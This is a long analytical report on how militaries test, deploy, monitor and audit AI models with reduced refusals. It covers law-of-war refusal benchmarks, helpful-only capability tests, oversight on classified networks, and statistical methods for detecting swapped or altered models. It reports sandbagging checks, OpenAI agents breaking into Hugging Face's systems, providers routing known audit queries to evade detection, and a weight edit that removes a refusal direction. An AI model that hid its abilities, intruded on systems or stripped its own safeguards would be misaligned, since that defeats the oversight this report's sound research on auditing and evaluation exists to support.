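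Even a two-sided count can miss partial answers, because a yes-or-no measure of refusal has no category for them. Half of the 18 frontier models in the paper tended to give partial help with caveats on the riskiest prompts.

### Tests based on the law of war

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) provides the closest military counterpart to those 15 dangerous prompts. It tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 322 prompts that break the 161 rules of customary law that the International Committee of the Red Cross has identified for armed conflict. The prompts include requests for ways to disguise fighters as civilians and for the tactics that best terrorise a population into submission. The models refused between 88.8% and 100% of the prompts. Mistral Large refused the fewest, complying with 36.

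Mavi and colleagues also counted how often a model explained its refusal. OpenAI's o3-mini did so for only 8% of the prompts and usually just apologised. After they added a system prompt listing acts forbidden by international law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 25% to 98%. An explanation helps an officer more than a bare refusal because it shows whether the model has found a legal problem or merely reacted to a word.

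This test is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction from EdgeRunner's. The paper gives examples of lawful counterparts, such as asking how troops can make sure they can be distinguished from civilians, but it reports refusal rates only for the unlawful prompts. A model that refused every request would therefore score 100%. Combining the two studies would not give a two-sided result for any model, because they have no model in common.

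Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, has a test called FORTRESS with the right structure. Its research arm, Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and publishes separate scores for a model's tendency to produce harmful content and its tendency to refuse harmless requests. Scale Labs scores replies against criteria written for each prompt and calls keyword-based checks "brittle", a criticism that would apply to the first step of EdgeRunner's method.

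No published test appears to compare how models respond to realistic questions from soldiers and to unlawful orders. Such a test would not be hard to assemble. The veterans could write an unlawful version of each of their questions, changing as little as possible, and military lawyers could check which versions are lawful.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models know the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulations, using 519 multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model must identify the limits on an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did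 worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

No model refused more than 1.7% of these questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions, largely because EdgeRunner set out to find refusals, whereas Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions by hand to avoid violent content that might trigger a filter. Both figures can be accurate, since a model's refusal rate depends on the questions it is asked.

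*ARMOR 2025* treats every refusal as a failure. This is fair because every question is legitimate, but the test therefore cannot show whether a model would refuse an unlawful order. A helpful-only model could score 95% on the law of proportionality and still plan a disproportionate attack for anyone who asked. The test measures knowledge of the law, while safety training mostly affects how a model uses that knowledge.

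Refusal tests have a related weakness, because the unlawful prompts in them are obviously unlawful. A real order to hit a hospital might just give coordinates and ask for the best time to strike, without mentioning the hospital. To address this, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts models in a simulated conflict and examines the legal and moral risk in the series of actions they choose. A model that never refuses can still do well in this kind of test by choosing lawful targets, and one that refuses every blatant request can do badly. *WARBENCH* (2026) also uses extreme scenarios to look for blind spots on international law. It acknowledges that testing commercial models on violent material may raise problems with the suppliers' terms of service.

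Refusal may not be the best response to an unlawful order. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's output against military doctrine and passes doubtful cases to a person. An army might well prefer this because someone who can be held accountable would make the decision. A tester would then have to examine the whole system, because the model would appear to fail if tested alone.

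### Testing with the refusals removed

AI laboratories have their own reason to build models that don't refuse, which is to test for dangerous capabilities. If a safety-trained model declines a tester's request to help plan a biological attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. A criminal who found a jailbreak, or a government that stole the weights, might get it to comply. A "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, gives a better idea of the most the model could do.

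Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of helpful-only snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), safety-trained snapshots and the final release candidate. According to the essay *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, and look for refusals or signs that the model was hiding its abilities by doing badly on purpose. The essay objects that this check works only if a model's visible reasoning shows that it is holding back. The same limitation would apply to tests of a model whose refusals had been removed.

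More recent system cards use helpful-only versions in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, but the helpful-only version tried and fell well short of the ability an autonomous campaign would need. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in the influence test for Mythos 5.1, released in September.

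Some tests measure what people achieve with a reduced-refusal model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute examined seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups that small can reveal a very large effect but could easily miss a moderate one.

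These tests are probably the best public evidence of what an unlocked model could do. If a supplier gave an armed force its helpful-only version, the results would apply almost directly and would show how much depended on the remaining safeguards. A version with reduced refusals only on military subjects would be a different model, somewhere between the two that the laboratory had tested.

Even the helpful-only results are not an upper limit on capability. A military customer might connect the model to classified databases, give it specialised software or train it further on its own records, and any of these could make it more capable than the version the laboratory tested. The tests also reflect the laboratory's worries rather than the customer's needs. Anthropic reported Opus 5's weakness at influence campaigns as a reassuring result, but for a psychological operations unit that wanted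 to automate its work, it would mean the unlocked model was not good enough.

### Errors in targeting and intelligence work

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can succeed even once at a very harmful task. An intelligence officer worries more about errors in ordinary work that the model usually gets right, and whether anyone will notice them.

Suppose an unlocked model reads 10,000 field reports, 20 of which contain signs of a planned ambush. It finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 reports. The model has judged 99% of the reports correctly and refused none, so it would do very well on most tests. Yet about five out of six of its warnings are false. If staff investigate every warning, the model may still be very useful, because they have 119 reports to read instead of 10,000. If they pass the warnings straight to a drone unit, the results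 could be disastrous. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a useful test has to include the people and procedures around the model.

The published military tests cover only the knowledge that military work requires. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) wrote four for EdgeRunner 20B, on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* argues that general benchmarks fail to assess specialised fields, and presents a military one. Both are useful for checking whether a model has lost knowledge after its refusals were edited out. But a model that knows the range of every artillery piece can still misread which village a report refers to, and these tests would not catch that mistake.

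Johns and colleagues found that models were more reliable at picking out facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing considerations or judging proportionality under uncertainty. This should worry anyone who plans to use a model for targeting. The paper mostly tested small or older models on multiple-choice questions, so newer models may well do better.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest models also have trouble with judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with expert teams in biology and related work. In each of the two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas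 were, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered. An intelligence assessment with the same faults would look thorough but could mislead its reader about what was important.

Removing refusals does not correct such faults. To find out how often an unlocked model is wrong, a tester needs past cases in which the truth is now known, such as reconnaissance reports that investigators later checked on the ground. The armed forces hold most of that material, so the Pentagon's testing offices are better placed than any supplier to run such a test. They would need to run it on the exact version soldiers will use, with the same system prompt, settings and filters.

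## Who can see how the model is used on a classified network?

Tests before deployment show how a model answers, but not what users later ask it. To find that out, someone has to read the prompts and replies or run a program that does. On a classified network, the military customer usually does this, and the supplier may learn nothing unless the customer tells it.

### Four places to run a model

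Whoever administers the computers can copy what passes through them, replace the software and turn the machines off. A contract can give some of these powers to another company, but that company's staff still need a login, a connection or permission to enter the building. The table shows who normally has each power in four kinds of deployment.

| Where the model runs | Who holds prompts and replies | Who can update the filters | Who can switch the model off | What the supplier learns of misuse |
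|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Supplier, and the customer if it keeps copies | Supplier | Supplier; the customer can only stop using it | Whatever its filters and reviewers catch |
| Government cloud run by a third party | Customer, and the operator if the contract allows | Customer or operator, using versions from the supplier | Customer or operator | What the customer or operator reports, unless the supplier's own staff have access |
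| Air-gapped network | Customer | Customer, once someone has carried the update in | Customer | What the customer lets someone carry out |
| Edge device | The unit that has the device | Whoever services the device | Whoever has the device, or a commander with a working radio link | Normally nothing |

A supplier that runs a model in its own cloud can compare one account's requests over several weeks, tighten a filter the same day and suspend the account. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026 because it controlled access to both. If a supplier promises not to store or read a customer's prompts, it gives up most of its ability to notice misuse.

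In a government cloud, a company other than the model's supplier typically runs a data centre that keeps official data separate from other customers' data. The supplier delivers the model, perhaps with a filter, and the operator installs both. On an air-gapped network, the customer's copy doesn't need the supplier's servers, so it would keep working even if the supplier ended the contract. The two arrangements can overlap, because a cloud for classified work is normally cut off from the public internet too. Staff at the supplier's headquarters may therefore be unable to see how the model is used even when it runs in a cloud.

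Edge devices, such as drones, are the hardest to monitor. A drone may keep a log in its memory, but nobody can read it if the drone doesn't come back. A filter has to share the drone's small computer with the main model. A remote off switch needs a radio link, which an enemy could jam or learn to use.

The Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic touched on this last problem. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a clause that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department wanted. Under it, the Pentagon would have kept the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Mowshowitz points out that the department could then leave out the override wherever it thought one inappropriate, for example because an enemy might use it. He considers that a reasonable motive, but it means the clause would not guarantee that anyone could stop the system.

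### What Anthropic can see of Claude

The best public evidence on supplier access comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits. Michael had accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over the military, so the company had a strong reason to show how little it could do.

Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, according to a sworn declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. He wrote that Anthropic provides a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no other role in deploying it. The deployed model does not change with use, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Even in the tests before deployment, the company only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

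The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard the other case, asked both sides how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It said it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and can influence a model only before the Pentagon deploys it. This described "existing arrangements", so a different contract could give a supplier more access.

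Anthropic had an interest in saying all this, but the government did not rebut the evidence in the California case and relied on Ramasamy's account of the testing for part of its own argument.

Michael disputed it in a new declaration to the appeals court. According to Anthropic's brief, he listed ways the company could affect its models before delivery and ways it could keep doing so afterwards. He also mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would then work for the Pentagon under its supervision. In California, the government's lawyers relied instead on the risk of a tampered update and said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

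The engineers' access may explain why accounts of Claude Gov conflict. In March 2026, thezvi wrote, partly from private sources, that its filters could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court record describes only a program that records risk scores, and it is more reliable on the filters. The claim about engineers could still be partly true. An engineer who helps an intelligence unit with its software might well see what the unit types, but would need permission to tell colleagues without clearances, so the company could, for practical purposes, remain unaware of it.

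This matters most when something goes wrong. On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the sworn evidence, but it was also the least awkward answer he could give. It doesn't show that Claude had no part in the strike, and the press had already reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models to identify targets in the same campaign.

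### When a contractor stands in between

Anthropic is separated from users partly because it supplies Claude through another company. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, an American company that builds data software for armed forces, according to the court text in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Palantir as hosting Claude inside secure military networks.

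Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and appears only in certain places. The Pentagon has not connected it to anything that can launch a weapon. An officer might therefore never write a full prompt. When the officer clicks a button marked "summarise", the contractor's program could collect a dozen reports, add instructions and send the text to the model. The contractor could record which database the reports came from and which screen or file received the summary. The model would get only the text, so a filter attached to it would have less information than the contractor's program.

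The contractor also has more control. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, so the host can remove a model without its supplier's help. Installing a replacement for Claude takes longer because it has to pass strict security reviews before it reaches a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even Microsoft Office takes months to install. Anthropic built and deployed a new filter for the public version of Fable 5 in under three weeks. On a classified network, an urgent filter fix could wait longer than that for approval.

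Enforcement is also awkward because Anthropic's usage policy for this work bound the contractors that ran the platforms. If a military user broke the policy, the contractor would be better placed than Anthropic to notice, but would have to report its own customer. A contractor whose main business is with the Pentagon has little reason to look hard for such a breach.

Anthropic could ask the contractor what the military was doing, but the Pentagon has made that risky. In his memorandum justifying the supply chain designation, Michael cited one executive's remark to a software vendor as having worsened Anthropic's "hostile posture." A supplier that has read the memorandum might decide not to ask.

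### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI says that deploying only in the cloud, running its own filters and using cleared staff will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. If that description is accurate, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had, because it can block requests and change its filters.

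The public cannot check most of the description. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract, and the released papers on xAI and Google contain no such section. Outsiders therefore don't know whether OpenAI's staff may read ordinary prompts or only flagged ones, how long anyone keeps them, or whether the Pentagon must approve a change to a filter. The redacted text may also specify what happens when OpenAI's filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful.

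The role of the cleared staff is also unclear. OpenAI says that its safety researchers will be "in the loop", which could mean anything from reading flagged requests daily to attending a quarterly meeting. The contract is more specific about the engineers, but The Intercept reports that their task is to help government employees deploy and use the system. An engineer at a combatant command might notice a breach, but could not watch every user and has a job that depends on the deployment going well.

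"Independently" is the hardest part of the claim to accept, because the Pentagon controls who enters its classified sites and what they may take out. A researcher who found evidence of illegal surveillance could raise it with cleared colleagues, but probably could not show it to OpenAI's full board, let alone publish it. OpenAI could still stop the service or end the contract. Outsiders would then learn that the relationship had broken down, but not necessarily why.

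The promise to stay in the cloud is easier to verify than the others, because a copy of the model on a drone would clearly break it. However, it rules out less than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, but a weapon with a data link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, at least until the link failed. A cloud model could also choose the targets before a much simpler program flew the drone. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the promise made no difference, because this work would happen in the cloud anyway.

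With cloud deployment, every request should pass through a point where OpenAI can run a filter. How much OpenAI can verify there depends on what the filter can detect from the text.

### What one request reveals

In intelligence work, a single prompt seldom makes a breach obvious. A request to "build a social credit score for every resident of Ohio" would be an exception.

Suppose an analyst gives the model 4,000 rows of phone location records, each with a device number, a time and a place code. The analyst asks which devices visited both Site 1 and Site 2 that week, and where each one was between midnight and five in the morning. The model returns twelve device numbers, each with the code for the place where its owner probably sleeps.

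The prompt and the reply could be identical in four different cases. The records could be made up for a training exercise. They could come from suspected arms smugglers in a foreign port. They could belong to Americans who attended a mosque in Tulsa, in data the Pentagon bought from a broker. Or they could belong to enemy officers, and another unit will bomb the places where they sleep.

A filter has to give identical texts the same score. The odds of a breach after reading a text equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that text appears in breaches than in legitimate work. If 10 of 1,000 such requests concern the people in Tulsa, the odds beforehand are 10 to 990. The text is equally common in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of a breach stays at 1%. OpenAI could block all 1,000 requests, including the 990 legitimate ones,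 or allow them all, including the 10 breaches. A better filter would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Now suppose the rows contain map coordinates instead of codes. A filter can easily recognise coordinates in the United States. If it flags every request that contains them, it might catch all 10 breaches along with 40 exercises on bases in the United States. One flagged request in five would then be a breach, which is a great improvement, and people could review all 50. But the reviewers could not settle a case from the text alone. They would have to ask where the records came from and whose phones they were, since a phone in Tulsa may belong to a foreign visitor. The filter would also miss an American whose phone was in Berlin.

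Then someone has to decide whether the contract prohibits the search. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, tested OpenAI's added surveillance language by arguing as a cynical Pentagon lawyer might. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he gives the example query "Who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on March 2nd?" He suggests that a lawyer could argue that a single search is not "tracking", because tracking implies persistence. Carson was looking for loopholes rather than predicting what the Pentagon would do, but OpenAI cannot train a filter to enforce its limit until it has decided whether the limit prohibits such a query, and the Pentagon may disagree with that decision.

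The bombing is even harder to detect, because it differs from the smuggling inquiry in what happens after the model replies. Even with every prompt and reply kept for years, an investigator would need the military's records to trace the twelve places from the reply into a target list. A complete set of Claude's logs might therefore not have answered the question that Bloomberg put to Amodei. The logs could rule Claude out if nobody had asked it anything related to the area, but if Claude had produced a summary about the area, they would not show how the military used it.

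Monitoring a whole account helps in some cases. If the analyst next asks for the blast radius of a particular bomb around one of the twelve places, the purpose becomes clear. Repeated searches for one device would also look more like tracking than a single search does. But if a colleague or a different program calculates the blast radius, the model's records no longer show the connection.

The supplier could ask for the software that sends requests to label each one with the source of the data, the legal authority for using it and the purpose of the work. A filter could then reject any request labelled as using bought data on Americans. This would probably prevent many honest mistakes, including the accidental collection that Amodei had warned the Pentagon about. But the customer or its contractor would write the labels, so OpenAI's filter would depend on the Pentagon's own description of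 its work.

OpenAI's filters can therefore catch blatant or careless requests and some patterns over time, but they cannot establish that its limits are being followed, which is what "verify" implies. To do that, OpenAI would need records of how the model's outputs are used, and no published part of its contract provides them.

### Why the military keeps suppliers out

The Pentagon has a good reason not to share prompts with suppliers. If a planner asks for a summary of tide tables and coastal defences at one harbour, the question alone may reveal where an attack will come. A supplier that kept a year of such questions would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The Pentagon also raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a risk. Anthropic fairly replied in its brief that the same concern applies to many leading AI companies, but this does little to justify sending the logs to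 any of them.

The other reason is the fear that a supplier might interrupt an operation. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A commander who relies on a model during an attack can't have a distant employee switch it off because of a filter alert, since the employee would know less about what was happening and might be wrong.

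Keeping the supplier off the network removes that risk, but the model may still refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the appeals court's opinion that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it can happen without any connection to Anthropic, and the Pentagon has to find it by testing the model before the operation.

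The ruling may discourage suppliers from monitoring how their models are used. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that a supply chain risk must involve hostile intent, and looked only at what a company does. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which objects that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but the passage it quotes raises a difficulty for OpenAI, which runs its own filters and so is far more able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was. The Pentagon has accepted those limits, so OpenAI is in no immediate danger. But if one of its filters blocked an operation that the Pentagon thought lawful, the government could use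 the same reasoning against it.

Secrecy and the fear of interruption do not justify going without monitoring, because a program that only records cannot stop an operation, and its records can stay on the classified network. Claude Gov already has such a program, though the California court's account of the undisputed facts does not identify anyone at the Pentagon who reads its scores.

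## What can an outside auditor learn by testing the model's behaviour?

Outsiders cannot read the logs on a classified network, but an auditor can study the model's replies if the customer or supplier lets the auditor send it requests. How much the auditor can learn from those replies depends on the claim being tested. The claim should have a specific form, such as "for customer X, on date D, safeguards A, B and C were active", because "this model is unlocked" is too vague to check.

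The claim must name the customer because a supplier can put different filters around the same weights for two customers, or for two workspaces of one customer. It must give the date, and perhaps the hour, because thresholds can change in minutes. It must also list versions and settings, because a filter can be active but set to block nothing. For the invented government version in the mine example, a full claim might read: "On 1 December, for the army's mine-clearance school, version 7 of the weights was running, request filter 3 blocked anything scoring above 0.90, and the customer logged every request."

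A model's name cannot replace that list. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "bound" if someone can later tell which configuration it was about, and "unbound" if not. For two months in spring 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the configuration. Across 69,600 replies, each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies. Four of the names included dates and were supposed to be fixed versions. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes cover, so many of the differences may have been harmless variations between servers. Even so, an auditor who tested one of those names in March could not have shown that the same configuration was still in use in May.

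A copy on an air-gapped network should be steadier, though its system prompt and filter settings can still change at any time.

### Four levels of access

An auditor might only be able to send requests to the model. Others may also be able to see settings and logs, inspect the weights, or read the supplier's training records. Each kind of access lets an auditor check different parts of the claim.

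| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests only | How the whole system replied to those requests at that time | Which safeguard caused a refusal; whether anyone keeps logs |
| Seeing settings and logs | Which filters were on, at what thresholds, and how they scored requests | Whether the records are complete and describe the system in use |
| Inspecting the weights | Whether they differ from a reference; how the model replies without filters | Which filters and monitoring surround the model in use |
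| Reading training records | Which refusal examples the supplier added or removed | Whether the finished model behaves as the supplier intended |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send requests to a model. It calls requests alone "black-box" access and full access to the weights "white-box" access. "Grey-box" access reveals some of the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents such as training records and deployment details. The paper argues that nobody can test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the test can also fix the model's replies to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Most importantly for a military model, an auditor who can only send requests cannot study a filter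 separately from the model behind it.

This last problem is worst when safeguards overlap. If the model is trained to refuse nearly every question about explosives, turning off an explosives filter might barely change its replies. To test the filter, the auditor needs requests that the model would answer and the filter should block. These are easy to find in cybersecurity, where Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in almost every attempt with its filters off, but much harder to find on subjects that safety training covers well.

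*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. Documents and weights can't replace that evidence, since even a well-documented filter may be misconfigured. But the argument holds only if the system handles the auditor's requests the same way as the customer's.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count a switch for turning filters off as a form of black-box access. Such a switch would answer much of the objection about filters without exposing any weights. Under their proposal, suppliers would disclose filter thresholds at the second of three levels of information and allow direct tests of the filters at the third.

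More access helps some audits more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. In the first, the auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. Extra queries and computing power helped much more than seeing inside the classifier, because the answer was an average of its outputs. A refusal rate is also an average of outputs, so an auditor who wants only that number would probably gain more from extra queries than from access to the weights.

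In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no output did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to internal layers improved the results. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, but a supplier might use a similar trick by showing an auditor replies from a model other than the customer's.

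The third audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the score averaged 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With full access and the most data, it reached 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training data. An auditor with deep access could become very confident in a detector that performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie, which matter most.

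*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide how much access outside auditors get, and often let them only send requests to the model. Access was limited even after a serious incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

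### Comparing the model with a reference

An auditor can learn the most from sending requests by comparing the customer's model with a reference version whose safeguards the auditor already knows. The auditor sends both models the same requests with the same settings. Replies are partly random, so even identical models can differ, and the auditor must determine whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

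The simplest method is to count refusals. Suppose the reference model refuses 120 of 200 requests and the customer's model refuses 90. The auditor splits all 400 replies at random into two groups of 200, counts the refusals in each, and repeats this thousands of times. Fewer than one in 200 of these random splits gives a gap of 30 or more, so the two models almost certainly refuse at different rates.

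A count of refusals would miss a model that answers just as often but less well. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole text instead. In the basic version of their test, the similarity *k* of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average *k* within the reference's replies + average *k* within the other model's replies − 2 × average *k* between the two sets.

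If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. It rises if replies resemble others from their own model more than they resemble the other model's. As before, shuffling the replies between the sets shows how large the result could get by chance.

In trials on altered open-weight models, the test typically caught the change 77% of the time. It also caught light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests the test could help auditors detect a model that someone has quietly retrained. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

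*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply to each prompt from the model under test. The auditor runs a reference model, generates 100 replies to the same prompt with it, and ranks all 101 by how improbable their wording is under the reference model. If the two models are the same, the single reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so replies that keep landing near one end across prompts show that the models differ. The test was good at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training.

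IRIS, a method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), tests which model is behind a service by asking for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers have a characteristic pattern. It can also estimate what share of requests goes to a second model. If *a* is the rate of odd-looking replies from the reference model, *b* the rate from the substitute model and *f* the rate the auditor observes, the share is (*f* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). If *a* is 5%, *b* is 45% and *f* is 17%, the substitute is handling 30% of requests.

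In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has changed over time. They search for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, even at the lowest randomness setting. A tiny change to the model can then make it always give the same word. They checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year.

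| Test | Replies needed from the model under test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200–250, about 10 to each of 20–25 prompts | As many replies from the reference |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100, one to each of 100 prompts | A copy of the reference to run, and 100 replies per prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | A number set by a pilot study | Sample replies from the reference and likely substitutes |
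| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 per check, three to each of five prompts | 50 earlier replies per prompt from the same service |

Researchers designed these tests mainly to catch companies that sell a cheap model under an expensive one's name, so an audit of military safeguards would have to adapt them. A military version is supposed to differ from the public one, so a difference between them proves very little. The auditor should instead compare the military model with the version that the contract describes. For a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, only the supplier can provide that version, so the auditor has to trust the supplier's copy or find an independent way to check it.

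The auditor also has to choose prompts that would reveal the safeguard in question. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different cyber filters. The test from Gao and colleagues would probably find no difference between them on ordinary Wikipedia text, but it should find one almost immediately on requests for working exploits. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that two models behave the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers, warns that such a result "should not be interpreted as certifying faithful serving".

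### Missed changes and false alarms

A provider can hide a change effectively by sending only some requests to the changed model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the Gao test on a service that sent some requests to a compressed version of the advertised model. When the compressed version handled 20% of requests, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged one that used only the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues did better. When a second model handled 30% of requests, they detected it 85% of the time, though only for pairs of models that a pilot study had shown to be distinguishable. A single office with an unlocked model might account for less than 1% of a department's requests, so an auditor who samples the whole department would almost certainly miss that model.

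A supplier could also recognise known test questions and send them to the approved model, while sending everything else to a different one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method using only the model's text output works reliably against a determined supplier. The Zhu test uses ordinary-looking requests, which are harder to recognise, but nobody has tried it against a supplier that knows the method. Log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, give a stronger signal, but many suppliers don't reveal them. Anthropic didn't when Cai's team checked in March 2025.

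False alarms are also a problem. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of the pairs, because the providers used different numerical precision or software. In one trial by Zhu and colleagues, the Gao test flagged a service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Putting the space back cut the rate at which it was flagged to 21%. A classified data centre is unlikely to have exactly the same hardware and software as the supplier's laboratory, so an auditor should expect small differences unrelated to safeguards.

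The auditor could set a tolerance in advance, as in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), so that the test reacts only to a shift large enough to matter. The paper applies this to behaviours such as toxic language, and the same approach should work for refusals. If the supplier cooperates, the auditor could also fix the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An unchanged model should then give nearly the same reply as the reference, word for word. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this leaves much less room for an undetected change.

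Even when a test correctly detects a change in a model, it does not identify what changed. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to identify an unnamed model that appeared online in August 2026. The test correctly placed it in a family of Chinese models, but the evidence could not establish the exact version. A separate analysis identified the same family but could not distinguish further training from a system prompt or a shared serving system. In a military audit, further training would mean that someone had altered the weights, while a system prompt might be just a paragraph of text added that day.

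### What the weights add

If the two sets of weights are identical, the supplier has not retrained or edited the model, and any difference in replies must come from the settings, the system prompt, the filters or the hardware.

If the numbers differ, the pattern of differences may show how someone changed them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The edit that removes a refusal direction *r* (a list of numbers scaled to length 1) from the layer's output replaces *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. An auditor who subtracts the new matrix from the old one gets *rr*ᵀ*W*, in which every column is a multiple of *r*. Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a less regular difference. Further training or rounding after the edit would blur the pattern, so its absence would not rule out such an edit.

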